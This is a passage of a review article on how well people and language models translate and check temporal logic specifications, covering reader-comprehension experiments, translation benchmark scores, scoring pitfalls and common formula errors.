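Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Complexity had no significant effect either, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on longer and more deeply nested specifications. The longest had only 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues consider all of them simple by the standards of real robots, so the result may not hold for longer specifications.

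### The tendency to approve

Participants did much better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. They were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, by 0.82 standard deviations, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss, by 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop once they find it, which would lead them to approve the flawed rules in the example above.

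Some of this imbalance comes from the task itself. A single losing plan proves that a specification is invalid, but a reader can be sure it is valid only by ruling out every losing plan. Someone who searches for a while and finds nothing will usually answer "valid", and will be right whenever the specification is valid. Correct approvals therefore require less understanding than correct rejections. Reviewers who stop searching too early will approve wrong specifications, as will reviewers who are inclined to say yes.

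The scoring probably overstates the problem somewhat. If a specification allowed a loss and a participant answered that no plan could satisfy it, the answer counted as wrong. A reviewer who made that mistake would still have rejected the specification, so participants would have let through fewer bad specifications than their error rate suggests.

Siu and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they reanalysed the data from *Little Tricky Logic*, in which participants had judged whether single traces satisfied LTL formulas. The participants did well overall but had more trouble recognising mismatches than matches.

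### Confidence and expertise

Participants rated how sure they were after each case. They were on average only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which is too small a difference to be of practical use in telling correct judgements from wrong ones.

The 13 people who said they were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The study therefore gives no reason to trust a specification because an expert feels sure about it, though with so few experts it could have missed a modest link between their confidence and their accuracy. Familiarity was associated with better scores, but the rank correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

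### Making readers show their work

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people would do better if they worked with a specification instead of just reading it. Teaching research has found that students often learn more when they actively use the material. The 55 participants again came mostly from the general public. In a new game, a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each person judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols, and could answer only that the rules always lead to a win or that they may lead to a loss.

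One group simply answered, while the other two first had to draw paths for the robot that obeyed the specification. They had to draw three winning paths before approving it, or a losing path before rejecting it. For one of these two groups, software checked each path and refused any that broke the rules.

| Condition | People | Gave up | Mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
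| Answer only | 17 | 4 | 62% (13) | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% (16) | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% (16) | 40 minutes |

The accuracy and time figures exclude the eight people the researchers judged to have given up. The comparison also excludes four others who thought aloud.

All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent without detectably improving their answers. But the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. A rough calculation from the figures above puts the effect of drawing with feedback between a 6 percentage point drop in accuracy and a 16 point gain. The experiment also lasted only one session, and Hurley and colleagues note that much of the evidence for active learning comes from courses lasting a semester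 or more.

These participants' overall mean of 65% doesn't show that they were better than those in the 2023 study, because they had two options instead of three.

The paths give some idea of what went wrong. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules they were supposed to obey. Some people had just entered anything to get past the question, but others had miscounted the time limit or overlooked a condition.

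People who drew permitted paths were more likely to judge a valid specification correctly, but when the specification was invalid, permitted paths more often accompanied wrong answers. This makes sense because someone who wrongly approved a specification could easily find three permitted winning paths to draw, which don't show whether it also permits losing ones. Some people who correctly rejected a specification had apparently drawn a losing path that the rules already excluded, so their reason for rejecting it was wrong. The accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how well people understood the rules.

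The tendency to approve specifications did not reappear, since validity had no significant effect on how often people judged them correctly. The two groups that drew paths had to do more work to approve a specification than to reject it, which may have discouraged approval, but this can't explain the results of the group that only answered. The evidence that people judge STL rules inaccurately is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are biased towards approving them. Confidence again did not predict whether an answer was right.

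One participant described a promising approach, which was to imagine that the robot is "suicidal" and wants to get caught. If the rules made that impossible, the participant checked whether the robot could still miss the deadline. A reviewer who applied this approach to the red light would ask how the light could behave incorrectly while satisfying F(r ∧ X G ¬r), and might soon think of two red flashes. But the method won't help someone who misreads F as referring to the first red state.

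### Understanding a formula and foreseeing its consequences

In both STL experiments, participants had to understand the rules and also work out every plan the rules allowed on a particular map. A person could understand every operator and still overlook a route past a red player.

Engineers can often leave the second job to software. Given the map and a formula for winning, a model checker could have settled these cases. The researchers chose a game because winning is easy to define, so each question had an objectively correct answer. In a real review, part of the intent usually exists only in people's heads, and no program can check a formula against that. The experiments are therefore good evidence against asking an untrained user to approve a robot's rules unaided, but weaker evidence about a trained engineer who knows the system, has colleagues and tools, and can spend a day on the review.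 That engineer may also face far longer specifications and a much vaguer intent than "win the game".

Evidence about understanding alone is less discouraging, but it doesn't show that trained readers are reliable. The researchers who translated LTL formulas into English in 2022 got 15% wrong. Older experiments used Z, a language that describes a system's states and operations with set theory and logic. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot's *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* reports four experiments with 120 people who knew some Z and had training in logic.

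In one of these, 40 people drew conclusions from "if … then" statements. Suppose a specification says that if a reactor's coolant is too hot, its status is not "OK". When told that the coolant was too hot, people correctly concluded that the status was not "OK" 98% of the time. When told that the coolant was not too hot, they should have concluded nothing, since the status might be bad for another reason, but only 73% of answers were right. Many practitioners in the survey by Fischbach and colleagues also read "if" as "if and only if", which English allows but Z does not.

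People with more experience with Z made fewer errors. In *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) used the results to build a tentative model of which parts of a specification are likely to mislead which readers.

Readers also tended to make the same mistakes. In a small pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating one simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that project teams may overlook such errors in walk-throughs and peer reviews. A second reviewer helps much less if they misread the specification in the same way as the first.

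*Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) tested 25 students in the last third of a course on Z. The students answered 89% of questions about symbols correctly and 79% of those about implications, but only 63% of those about operations whose specification did not cover every situation. In one of these questions, the precondition of an operation for adding an item left out some cases. It is harder to notice what a specification omits than to explain what it states. This is a problem for reviewers of temporal formulas, because many common mistakes, such as leaving out G, omit a constraint.

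### Reviewing specifications that a machine wrote

Language models can now draft specifications, which leaves people to review formulas they did not write. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied this kind of review with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. The specifications were assertions written by older language models, each stating a condition that a function's result should satisfy. Participants saw a function, its description and an assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct. These assertions have no temporal operators, and judging them doesn't require planning a route.

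The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, roughly 4 out of 5. Neither general programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted accuracy.

Approval from such reviewers is therefore weak evidence that an assertion is correct. Given 100 correct and 100 incorrect assertions, they would approve 74 of the correct ones and 51 of the incorrect ones, so about 41% of the approved assertions would be wrong. If only a tenth of the assertions were wrong to begin with, about 7% of the approved ones would still be wrong.

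One function takes two lists and returns the numbers they have in common, sorted and without repeats. An incorrect assertion about it requires a shared number to appear twice in the result if it appears twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised it as incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. Even a large panel of reviewers would have been almost useless for telling the two apart, because both would have received nearly the same share of approvals.

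These figures don't directly cover specifications that are too weak, the kind of error that matters most for LTL. Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as incorrect if it rejected some result that the function should produce, but as correct if it was merely too weak. Participants separately rated how completely each assertion described the function, and the researchers conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. But the ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the share of bugs that the assertions could catch, so they offer little protection against weak specifications.

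*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* proposes plain-English explanations as a way for non-experts to check machine-written formulas. Its experiments measured how accurate and consistent the formulas were, but did not test whether the explanations helped readers. Kaufman and colleagues tested comments on assertions and found no significant improvement, even when the comments were exactly right. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, readers' accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% for assertions without a comment. That difference was not statistically significant, though accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with accurate ones. Readers of incomplete comments were also significantly more confident than those who had no comment.

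A follow-up with ten programmers who thought aloud suggests why people miss some errors. The programmers often compared an assertion with the description clause by clause, which works well when a clause is missing or plainly different. They mostly used counterexamples to confirm suspicions they already had, so they might never look for one if an assertion seemed right. In the main experiment, participants took an average of 123 seconds to recognise an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

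In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated how well machine-written specifications of C programs captured what the programs were meant to do. They gave similar ratings to the reference specifications. These high ratings do not show that the students would have caught an error, because reviewers can be confident and wrong.

Careful expert reading can still find many errors. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a review of 300 programming problems with specifications in the proof language Lean. One of the paper's authors, who had experience with Lean, compared each component with the English description, without help from a language model. The reviewer could record an error only with a test case that exposed it and a corrected file. The review found 21 of the 22 errors that the researchers eventually confirmed.

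The 95% figure doesn't mean the reviewer catches 95% of all errors, because nobody knows how many errors both the review and the proofs missed. The reviewer also belonged to the team that built the collection and followed a much stricter procedure than most reviewers do. Still, reading caught errors that proof had not. Nine of the wrong specifications already had a correct formal proof that they agreed with a second, executable version, but in each case both versions contained the same mistake.

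## How accurate are automated translators?

Published scores for programs that translate English into LTL range from below 10% to 100%, and much of this spread comes from differences between the tests. In a June 2026 benchmark, the best general-purpose language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote a formula equivalent to the expected one for about two thirds of the sentences. Its score fell to 48% when it also had to connect each sentence to facts about a particular robot. None of the evaluations below includes the general-purpose models of late 2026, which may well do better.

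### Lifting, translation and grounding

Many translators work in three steps. They first replace phrases in the input sentence with placeholders (lifting), then translate the sentence's temporal structure into a formula over these placeholders, and finally match each placeholder to one of the system's atomic propositions (grounding).

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example sentence about a warehouse robot. Lightly paraphrased, it requires that at every moment the robot is dropping off the long chair at the loading dock, waiting, or looking for the glass for alcoholic drinks.

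1. Lifting replaces the three activities with placeholders, so the sentence now requires prop_1, prop_2 or prop_3 to be true at every moment.
2. Translation gives G(prop_1 ∨ prop_2 ∨ prop_3).
3. Grounding replaces prop_1 with deliver(bench, loading_dock), prop_2 with idle, and prop_3 with search(wine_glass).

Translation is easy here because the lifted sentence already reads much like the formula. Grounding requires knowing that the robot's software lists the long chair as a bench. A translator that writes "chair" instead of "bench" produces a formula with the right structure that refers to the wrong object or to nothing.

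A general-purpose language model can also write the whole formula in one step. Either way, a score means little unless the reader knows which steps the test covered. Some tests supply sentences that are already lifted, so they measure only the middle step.

### From patterns to language models

According to Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, the earliest translators used hand-written rules. Researchers collected common types of requirement with a formula for each, or wrote grammars for a restricted form of English. These rules worked well only for sentences that fitted them. Researchers then trained neural networks on pairs of sentences and formulas. The networks handled more varied wording but remained sensitive to phrasing. Since about 2023, most work has used large language models, either by training them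 further on such pairs (fine-tuning) or by giving them instructions and perhaps a few examples (prompting).

Andresel and colleagues list scores for several now-obsolete systems on 36 hard sentences released with nl2spec, a 2023 translation tool. A pattern-based program translated one sentence correctly, and a fine-tuned T5, a small language model, translated two. With prompting alone, GPT-3.5 translated 12 and OpenAI's Codex translated 16. Researchers were already reporting scores above 90% on easier collections, but English and colleagues point out that those scores typically covered only lifted sentences.

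A translator from November 2026 uses patterns in a new way. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, argue that a robot with little computing power doesn't need a model that can write arbitrary text. Their small neural network answers fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether it names a place the robot must never enter, and which place that is. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four answers are enough to produce

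F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2

The translator always produces valid syntax, but it can't produce a formula that its patterns don't cover. A second version handles nested requirements by building the formula one level at a time, so a wrong choice near the top affects everything below it. On instructions for a mining rover, the researchers' method made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model they tried. They compared it only with models that can run locally, so the result doesn't show how it would perform against the largest models.

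### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Two large evaluations from spring 2026 mostly cover models that were already old. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 306 sentences derived from *Little Tricky Logic*, the 2022 study of students and researchers, and 141 drawn mainly from textbooks. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) used VERIFY, a collection of 218,871 requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace, medical devices and home automation. Quansah and Bonnah trained their own translator on most of it and tested that translator and several other systems on the rest.

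The table shows these results alongside those of the other evaluations. "Alone" means the model received only a prompt, without the researchers' additional software.

| Evaluation | Test sentences | Who provides the propositions? | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues, lifted | Three sets built from 43 templates | The test, as placeholders | NL2TL with fine-tuned T5: 100%; nl2spec with GPT-4.1-mini: 88–92% |
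| English and colleagues, all steps | The same three sets | The translator | NL2TL: 46–60%; nl2spec and NL2LTL: 26–38% |
| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | 112 spacecraft requirements | The translator | GPT-4o alone: 44%; DeepSeek-V3 alone: 35%; Req2LTL with GPT-4o: 88% |
| Andresel and colleagues | 70 common requirements | The translator | Qwen2.5-14B alone: 69%; with LTLGuard: 79% |
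| Danso and colleagues | 447 sentences | The test | Average of all settings: 24%; best setting, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 72% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Held-out part of VERIFY | The test, with definitions | GPT-4o: 8–15%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 9–15%; Gemini 1.5 Pro: 7–13%; NeuroNL2LTL: 28% |
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences for 897 distinct formulas | The test, as placeholders | Claude Opus 4.7: 68–69%; GPT-5.5: 63–67%; GPT-5.4: 59%; Mistral Medium: 51–54%; DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 45–47% |
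| *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* | 15 requirements from seven documents | The translator | GPT 5.2: 83%; Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 81%; Claude Opus 4.5: 75%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 73%; Llama 3.3 Nemotron: 69%; GPT 5-mini: 63% |

For Quansah and Bonnah's general-purpose models, the lower figure is for a prompt without examples (zero-shot) and the higher is for a prompt with five examples. The ranges for Bayat and colleagues also compare prompts without and with examples.

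#### Templates and random formulas

English and colleagues generated their test sentences by filling templates with actions and objects from a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a traffic-control system. They also tested each step separately. In lifting, the phrases GPT-4.1-mini picked out overlapped with the expected ones by 93% to 97%. Grounding was much less accurate. In the warehouse, the best model grounded 34% of individual propositions correctly, and it grounded every proposition in a sentence correctly only 13% of the time.

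The full-process scores are therefore puzzling. NL2TL scored 46% in the warehouse, although the translator could rarely have had all its propositions right. The paper also reports how often each system's formula accepts one example trace and rejects another, and eight of these nine figures are identical to the full-process scores. So the full-process scores probably measure success on two traces, which is easier than writing an equivalent formula. For example, the common wrong formula for "red is on exactly once", F(r ∧ X G ¬r), would pass if the good trace had one red state and the bad trace had none.

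To get more varied formulas than 43 templates allow, Bayat and colleagues used software to generate random formulas and turn them into stiff but faithful English, which three language models then paraphrased. The formulas contain up to 80 operators and propositions, and temporal operators are nested up to nine deep. Few engineers would write formulas this complex, and accuracy fell as complexity increased. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but Claude Opus 4.7's score of 68% doesn't mean it would get a third of ordinary requirements wrong.

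The researchers also adapted some of the formulas to a robot that moves between coloured regions. Claude Opus 4.7 got 48% of these right. Grounding probably accounts for part of the drop, but the two scores are not directly comparable because this test used only some of the formulas.

#### Requirements from real documents

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* uses 112 requirements that engineers wrote for two spacecraft systems, one that tracks the sun and one that manages propulsion. These requirements average 44 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 15 in the academic collections the paper also uses. For each requirement, two members of a five-person expert team independently wrote a formula. They settled their differences by discussion, and a senior engineer reviewed the result. The team left out requirements with explicit time limits, which LTL cannot express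 conveniently, and those that didn't involve time.

The paper's own system, Req2LTL, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 44% to 88%. It has the language model break a requirement into a tree of conditions and time expressions, then converts the tree to LTL by fixed rules. GPT-4o is an older, weaker model, and newer models might gain less from this structure.

The August 2026 study *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* had six models each translate 15 requirements five times, in separate sessions. The researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. Depending on the model, the first try was correct 63% to 83% of the time, and at least one of the five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements. The higher figures are relevant only if someone can tell which attempt is correct, and people are often poor at that.

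Each of the 15 requirements is worth almost seven percentage points, so the gap between GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview means little. Success rates also varied far more between requirements than between models. Averaged over the six models, first-try success was 100% for two requirements and 17% for another.

#### Small models with help

Andresel and colleagues worked with models small enough to run on a company's own computers, which matters if requirements are confidential. Their tool, LTLGuard, restricts the model's output to valid syntax, adds similar sentences with their formulas to the prompt, and can check whether requirements conflict. LTLGuard helped the three weaker models far more than the strongest one. Phi-3-mini went from 24% to 64% correct, while Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest, went from 69% to 79%. However, adding only the grammar of LTL to the prompt halved Qwen's score to 34%.

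### Why the scores differ so much

A translator's score can depend heavily on the test. NL2TL, a 2023 method, scored 100% on lifted sentences from English and colleagues' templates, about 96% on the academic collections in the aerospace paper, 65% on the spacecraft requirements and 7% on VERIFY. Researchers used different versions of the method, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

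#### Names and unreadable formulas

Software can compare two formulas only if they use the same propositions. If one formula has "granted" where the other has "grant", a checker treats them as unrelated. Test designers can supply the names, but models don't always use them. According to Quansah and Bonnah, general-purpose models scored low on VERIFY mainly because they used propositions that did not match the definitions they were given. GPT-4o, when given no examples, also produced valid syntax in only 67% of its answers.

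Accuracy scores can change a great deal depending on how researchers treat answers that their software cannot check. Danso and colleagues also tested the newer Claude 4.5 on 56 lightly edited security requirements from VERIFY. With the propositions supplied, it scored from 38% to 59% depending on the prompt, far above the 9% to 15% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved on Quansah and Bonnah's test set. The newer model probably explains some of the difference. But Danso and colleagues leave out formulas that their software cannot compare with the expected ones, and the percentages fit 32 counted answers rather than 56. If only 32 were counted, the 59% represents 19 correct answers, and counting the omitted answers as wrong would lower it to 34%.

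#### Averages and best settings

The 24% and the 72% in the table come from the same paper. Danso and colleagues combined their seven models with three prompting techniques and three ways of presenting the task: asking for a formula with little explanation, adding a detailed description of LTL, or having the model build the formula as Python code. The 24% is an average over all these settings, including old models with minimal instructions, and only about half of the outputs were valid formulas. The 72% comes from the best combination, which used Python.

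The average score understates the accuracy a user can expect, because a user would choose a good model and a sensible prompt. The best score probably overstates it somewhat, because the highest of many results is usually partly due to luck. Choosing the model and prompt on one set of sentences and measuring accuracy on another would give a better estimate.

#### Few templates and familiar questions

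Bayat and colleagues also ran their five models on the formulas behind English and colleagues' templates. Claude Opus 4.7 got 69% right without examples and 76% with them, although a fine-tuned T5, a far smaller and older model, had scored 100% on sentences built from the same templates. A model trained on sentences from a few dozen templates can learn which formula belongs to each, including the conventions of whoever wrote them, so T5's higher score does not mean it is better at logic.

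One of these conventions concerns the word "if". The templates include an "if … then" sentence that requires prop_3 two steps after prop_1, provided that prop_2 holds in the step between. The expected formula is

G(prop_1 ∧ X prop_2 ⇒ X X prop_3)

although the sentence does not contain "always". In the examples that Bayat and colleagues give their models, "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" becomes prop_1 ⇒ G prop_2, without a G around the whole formula. The first convention suits most real requirements, while the second is more literal. A translator that consistently follows either one will lose marks on the other test. This can't account for all of Claude Opus 4.7's errors, since its score on the templates went up when it saw the examples.

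The test questions may also have been in the models' training data. Danso and colleagues could not rule this out because some of their material is public on GitHub, and they note that if it was, their scores are an upper bound on the models' ability.

Andresel and colleagues measured a related effect. Their collection of example translations included near-copies of 15 of the 36 hard sentences from nl2spec. Their translator got 27 of the 36 right with the near-copies and 18 without them. The near-copies were in the prompt rather than the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much contamination inflates other scores, but it does show that a few familiar sentence patterns can make a large difference on a small test.

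#### Faulty test sentences

The English sentences in a benchmark sometimes differ in meaning from their formulas. This is a particular risk when a language model has paraphrased the sentences. Bayat and colleagues reviewed every paraphrase that all five of their models had failed to translate correctly. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points.

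The correction was reasonable but one-sided, because it repaired faulty sentences only when no model had produced the expected formula. Checking a random sample of all the paraphrases would give a better estimate of how many faults remain. If other machine-generated collections contain similar faults, scores on those collections may understate how accurate translators are.

### Correct translations that count as wrong

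The crudest way to score a translation is to compare its symbols with those of the expected formula. This can reject correct translations of even simple requirements. Both (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) and F r ∧ G(r ⇒ X G ¬r) mean that red is on exactly once, but a string comparison accepts only the one in the answer key. The aerospace paper scored its academic collections this way. For its spacecraft requirements, it confusingly uses "exact match" to mean that two experts agreed the formulas had the same meaning.

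Most recent evaluations check semantic equivalence with software instead. This solves the problem above, but it can still reject a correct translation. Suppose the instruction is "visit street 5, then house 4". Schön and colleagues translate this as

F(street_5 ∧ F house_4)

Another translator might write

F(street_5 ∧ X F house_4)

which requires the robot to be at the house at least one step after it is at the street. If the two places don't overlap, the robot can't be at both in the same state, and the formulas permit exactly the same journeys. But an equivalence checker considers all possible traces, including one on which the robot is in both places at the start and never returns to either. The first formula accepts this trace and the second rejects it, so the second counts as wrong. The test designer could prevent this by telling the checker which propositions can't be true together.

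Ambiguous English causes more trouble, because the answer key usually contains one reading. One of the hard sentences from nl2spec is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually". The expected formula is

G(¬(a ∧ b) ⇒ F c)

which applies whenever at least one of a and b is false. Without a near-copy to guide it, LTLGuard produced

G((¬a ∧ ¬b) ⇒ F c)

which applies only when both are false. If a is always true and b and c are always false, the first formula is violated and the second is satisfied. Many readers would take the English to mean the second. When Andresel and colleagues put a near-copy of the sentence back into the example collection, LTLGuard gave the expected answer. When they changed the formula stored with that near-copy, LTLGuard's answer changed with it. Getting this question right therefore depends on knowing the test author's convention.

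Andresel and colleagues rescored the 36 sentences and accepted any plausible reading. Without near-copies, this raised the number of correct answers from 18 to 23. In their own set of 70, the answer key for "The system shall eventually reach a safe state" is G F safe, which requires the system to be safe infinitely often. The translator wrote F safe, which is closer to the English, but was marked wrong.

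In other cases the expected formula relies on knowledge that the sentence doesn't contain. One spacecraft requirement states that, in a certain navigation mode, the output "will be set to" one of four computations. GPT-4o's formula required this to hold at every moment in that mode. The experts' formula used F ("eventually"), because the system may need time to choose a computation. GPT-4o's answer was wrong for this spacecraft, but a human translator with only the sentence might have written the same thing, so the score partly reflects missing background information.

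People can judge such cases more flexibly than software. In the August 2026 study, the researchers used their own formulas only as a guide and accepted other names and other reasonable translations. This is probably one reason its scores are higher than those of most other tests, although it also used newer models than many of them. However, judging by hand is slow, and people can overlook errors.

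Some researchers now use a language model to judge translations. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) does this for a related logic that describes what groups of agents can achieve. If a translation isn't identical to the expected formula, a model judges whether the two have the same meaning. The model can recognise that two differently named propositions refer to the same thing. But it might also misread a formula in the same way as the translator did, so its verdicts need checking against human ones.

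In all these tests, an expected formula stands in for the author's intent. Schön and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that a translation is equivalent to the formula the user intended, and explicitly use the formula in the dataset as a substitute. How well that formula captures the intent depends on the person or program that wrote it.

### Comparing translators with people

Danso and colleagues took much of their material from *Little Tricky Logic*, so their results can be compared, cautiously, with the human ones. In *Little Tricky Logic*, US logic students got 53% of their formulas right and researchers 72%. Claude 4.5 got between 46% and 54% right on a sample of 56 sentences from the same source, with the propositions supplied. The best older setting scored 72%, which happens to match the researchers' score.

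These numbers don't show that automated translators are as good as students or researchers. Each person in the human study translated only a few sentences, while the models' test set had 306. The models may have seen the published questions and answers, and their scores leave out formulas that the software couldn't compare. The 72% is also the best result from many settings, while the researchers' figure is an average over 29 people with varying experience of LTL.

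A fair comparison of people and models would use sentences new to both and give both the same background information. Both would receive the same list of propositions, or both would choose their own. If the model's software corrects syntax errors, the people should have a syntax checker too. Unreadable answers should be scored the same way for both, and the model's settings should be fixed before the test begins.

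The human participants should include people who write specifications professionally, since the available figures come mostly from students. The annotators in the aerospace study already did part of such a test by writing their formulas independently before comparing them. The share of requirements on which they first disagreed would roughly indicate how consistent experts are, but it could miss errors that both annotators made.

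The test would also need a better standard than a single expected formula. One option is to have someone who wants a particular behaviour write the English. If a person's formula and a model's formula were not equivalent, software could compute a trace that satisfies only one of them, and the writer could say whether that trace was acceptable. This would also credit a translator for finding an ambiguity that the writer had not noticed.

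Finally, most of these tests do not let the translator ask questions. An engineer can ask a colleague whether "a and b do not hold" means that both are false or that at least one is, and a language model could ask its user. Tests that make them guess therefore measure only part of their ability.

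## What kinds of mistakes do automated translators make?

Automated translators most often apply an operator to the wrong part of a sentence. They also mix up similar operators, leave out conditions, reverse implications and use propositions that the system doesn't have. The one study that measured whether wrong formulas were too weak or too strong found slightly more that were too weak. Many of the mistakes look like human ones, but nobody has shown that models share people's misconceptions.

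### Operators in the wrong place

Quansah and Bonnah hand-sorted 100 wrong formulas from their trained translator, NeuroNL2LTL. Each formula was well formed, true of some traces and false of others. In 41, an operator had the wrong scope, covering too much or too little of the formula. In another 28, "until" was confused with a related operator. Of the rest, 17 had a wrong, missing or invented proposition, 9 had other grounding failures, and 5 fitted none of these groups. With a sample of 100, each figure could be off by up to ten percentage points.

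In their example of a scope error, a translator writes (a U b) ⇒ c instead of a U (b ⇒ c). Suppose a is true only in the first state, b only in the second, and c never. The intended formula accepts this trace immediately, because b is false in the first state and so b ⇒ c is true. The translator's formula is too strong and rejects the trace, because a U b is true in the first state and c is false.

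Danso and colleagues also found that scope and nesting were the main problem. The models' propositions overlapped with the expected ones by 57%, but their operators agreed only 37% of the time and the whole structure matched in 19% of cases. Some of those structural differences are harmless, since equivalent formulas can look different. The phrase "after the last state in which x1 holds" often led to real errors. Suppose blue must stay on after the last red state. The formula G(r ⇒ X G b) applies the rule after the first red state instead, so it wrongly rejects a panel that shows red, nothing, red, and then blue forever.

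Older translators made different mistakes. *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* (2021) reports that its fully trained models always produced the right LTL structure for robot commands and made errors only in propositions and grounding. Scope errors probably became more visible when researchers began testing more varied sentences.

### One operator for another

The models that Danso and colleagues tested sometimes wrote F ("eventually") instead of G ("always"), or the reverse. For two traffic lights that must never be green together, replacing G with F turns G ¬(green1 ∧ green2) into F ¬(green1 ∧ green2), which allows both lights to be green at every moment but one.

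NeuroNL2LTL's most common operator swaps replace until with weak until or release. Release, written x R y, requires y to hold up to and including the first state where x holds, or forever if x never does. Using weak until makes the formula too weak because the awaited event no longer has to happen.

Translators can also leave an operator out. When GPT-4o translated the spacecraft requirement about four navigation computations, it omitted F, which made the formula too strong because it required an output immediately.

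A second example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* is less clear-cut. While a navigation system uses two modules, its attitude angle must be a weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to a single module or GPS returns. The experts' formula and GPT-4o's are, in shortened form:

- G(dual ⇒ (average U (single ∨ gps)))
- G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) ⇒ average)

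The paper criticises GPT-4o for dropping the "until" operator and flattening the nested structure. It traces the error to an early step where GPT-4o joined "dual" to the exceptions with "and" instead of making "dual" alone imply the rest. The formulas do differ if dual mode ends without either exception, because only the experts' formula still requires the average in that case.

But the experts' formula is also flawed. It requires one of the exceptions to happen eventually, so it rejects a system that correctly averages two modules forever. The English sentence doesn't guarantee that GPS will return. The two formulas would agree if the experts had used weak until and dual mode always lasted until one of the exceptions. GPT-4o's formula is arguably closer to the English sentence than the experts' is.

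### Reversed implications and missing halves

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, the August 2026 study of 15 requirements, the hardest one permits a manual override except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini gave a typical wrong answer:

G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) ⇒ X override)

Here "auto" means that an automatic mode is active and "override" means that manual override is permitted. The formula requires override to be permitted under certain conditions but never forbids it. If EMCON is active throughout, the "if" part is always false, so a system that permits override the whole time satisfies the formula. The implication needs to run the other way, as in G(override ⇒ (¬emcon ∧ ¬hero)).

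The X operator causes a second problem when EMCON begins one step after a normal state, because the formula then requires the system to permit override just when it should withdraw that permission. So the formula accepts some forbidden behaviour and rejects some correct behaviour.

Like automated translators, people reverse implications. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) takes this error type from a 2008 study in which Barker-Plummer and colleagues analyzed 604,000 wrong translations by students, though those translations did not involve temporal logic.

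Another requirement is that only the user who started a call may talk and the others may only listen. Many formulas covered just one of these roles. A formula that lets the caller talk but doesn't restrict the others would also accept a call in which everyone talks.

The study's most common error was missing logic of this kind, with 32 cases. It was followed by badly formulated propositions (29), formulas that could be true when the requirement was violated (23) and missing temporal operators (18). The success rates imply that 114 of the 450 formulas were wrong. The override and call requirements account for 47 of those, so a different set of 15 requirements could easily have put another error first.

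### The wrong propositions

The general-purpose models that Quansah and Bonnah tested used names that did not match the supplied definitions and invented propositions that were not on the supplied list. A formula with an invented proposition doesn't constrain the real system as intended until someone connects that proposition to something in the system.

A translator can use a proposition from the list and still choose the wrong one. Quansah and Bonnah pair the sentence "the sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle" with definitions for a car, where p means that the car is leaving its lane and r means that someone has requested a driver override. A translator that ignores these definitions might write G(p ⇒ F r). This formula has the right structure, but it means that every lane departure is eventually followed by an override request.

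The August 2026 study describes subtler problems. Models sometimes packed several conditions into one proposition, or defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as separate propositions instead of negating the first. Unless another formula makes the two mutually exclusive, a checker will consider traces on which a connection both succeeds and fails.

### What makes a sentence hard?

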